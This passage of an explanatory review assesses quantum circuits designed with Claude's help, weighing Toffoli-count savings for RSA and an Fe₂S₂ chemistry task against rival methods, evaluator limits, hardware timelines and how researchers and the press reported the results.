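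Li and colleagues ran into this when they moved from single components, which they credit Gu and colleagues with improving, to a complete circuit for RSA. The stages of that circuit share ancillas, so editing one stage often didn't lower the peak, or left phases that a later stage had to clean up. Their large gains came from redesigning the stages together.

An improved component may also be part of an algorithm that isn't the best available. Claude's chemistry task used the same Fe₂S₂ cluster, and Claude reduced the main part of each step from about 55,000 Toffolis to 15,000. But Fu and Shang compared the complete calculation with their own method, which represents the molecule differently, and found an almost 100-fold advantage for theirs. The two methods make different approximations, so the comparison isn't exact, but an improvement of less than fourfold in one component can't make up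 a difference of that size.

Gu and colleagues optimized the less efficient method because their evaluator could check it. The more efficient method relies on rotations that create superpositions, which the evaluator can't handle. Fu and Shang have since worked out how to verify such rotations exactly, but they leave open whether their evaluator could guide an automated search. Until an evaluator for such rotations guides the search, it will tend to improve algorithms that are easy to check, and these may not be the ones people run.

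Even if a saving held for a whole application, how much sooner the application became possible would depend on how fast hardware improved. Suppose the number of physical qubits in the best machine doubled every two years. An application that needed half as many would then become possible two years earlier. A 12-fold cut in Toffolis with the same number of logical qubits would bring it forward by only about seven months, because lowering the surface-code distance in the earlier example from 21 to 19 takes 18% fewer physical qubits. The run would also be more than 12 times shorter, which could matter more if the old circuit would have taken months to run.

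The doubling time is only an assumption, and hardware plans are often delayed. QuEra intends to offer a fault-tolerant machine called Libra through Amazon's cloud service in 2028, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*. Křelina reports that Quantinuum expects its own, Apollo, by 2029. Claude may also contribute to the hardware, since QuEra has used it to automate some of the laser controls in its machines and is considering doing the same for other parts.

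Shirobokov and colleagues take a similar view to Anthropic's, writing that the timeline for scientific breakthroughs depends as much on algorithms as on hardware. RSA is evidence for this, since better designs cut the size of the machine needed to break it 20-fold in six years. "Could arrive sooner" is therefore a reasonable claim about better circuits in general. But nobody has shown how much these eight circuits would shorten the timeline, and the Fe₂S₂ result suggests that some of them may not shorten it.

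### What other researchers and the press made of it

The outside assessments are largely favorable and come mostly from groups working on similar methods. Crichigno and Flammia, who also used Claude, likewise assume that circuits designed by AI agents can be trusted if a classical program can verify them. Khattar and colleagues at Google arrived at the same approach and are offering $150,000 in prizes in a public competition based on it. Fu and Shang agree that following one string at a time is an exact method for circuits of this kind, but they also show what the method excludes.

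The same design process can also give much smaller gains. For one of the financial circuits Sharma and Lau produced with it, the product of Toffolis and qubits was only 1.31 times lower than for their reference circuit.

These groups criticize the evaluator, the baseline and the choice of algorithm, but none treats the missing hardware run as a flaw. Omitting one is normal in this field.

Press coverage was less consistent. 林 distinguishes the estimates from a hardware test in the opening paragraph. Antipov's headline gives the 17-fold figure, but the article leaves the unsolved hardware problems to the last paragraph. Křelina mentions that a classical simulator evaluated the designs but doesn't say that no quantum computer ran them. He also describes the combined measure as the number of qubits and the length of the computation, but the study counted Toffoli gates, and that count can't show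 how long they would take to run.
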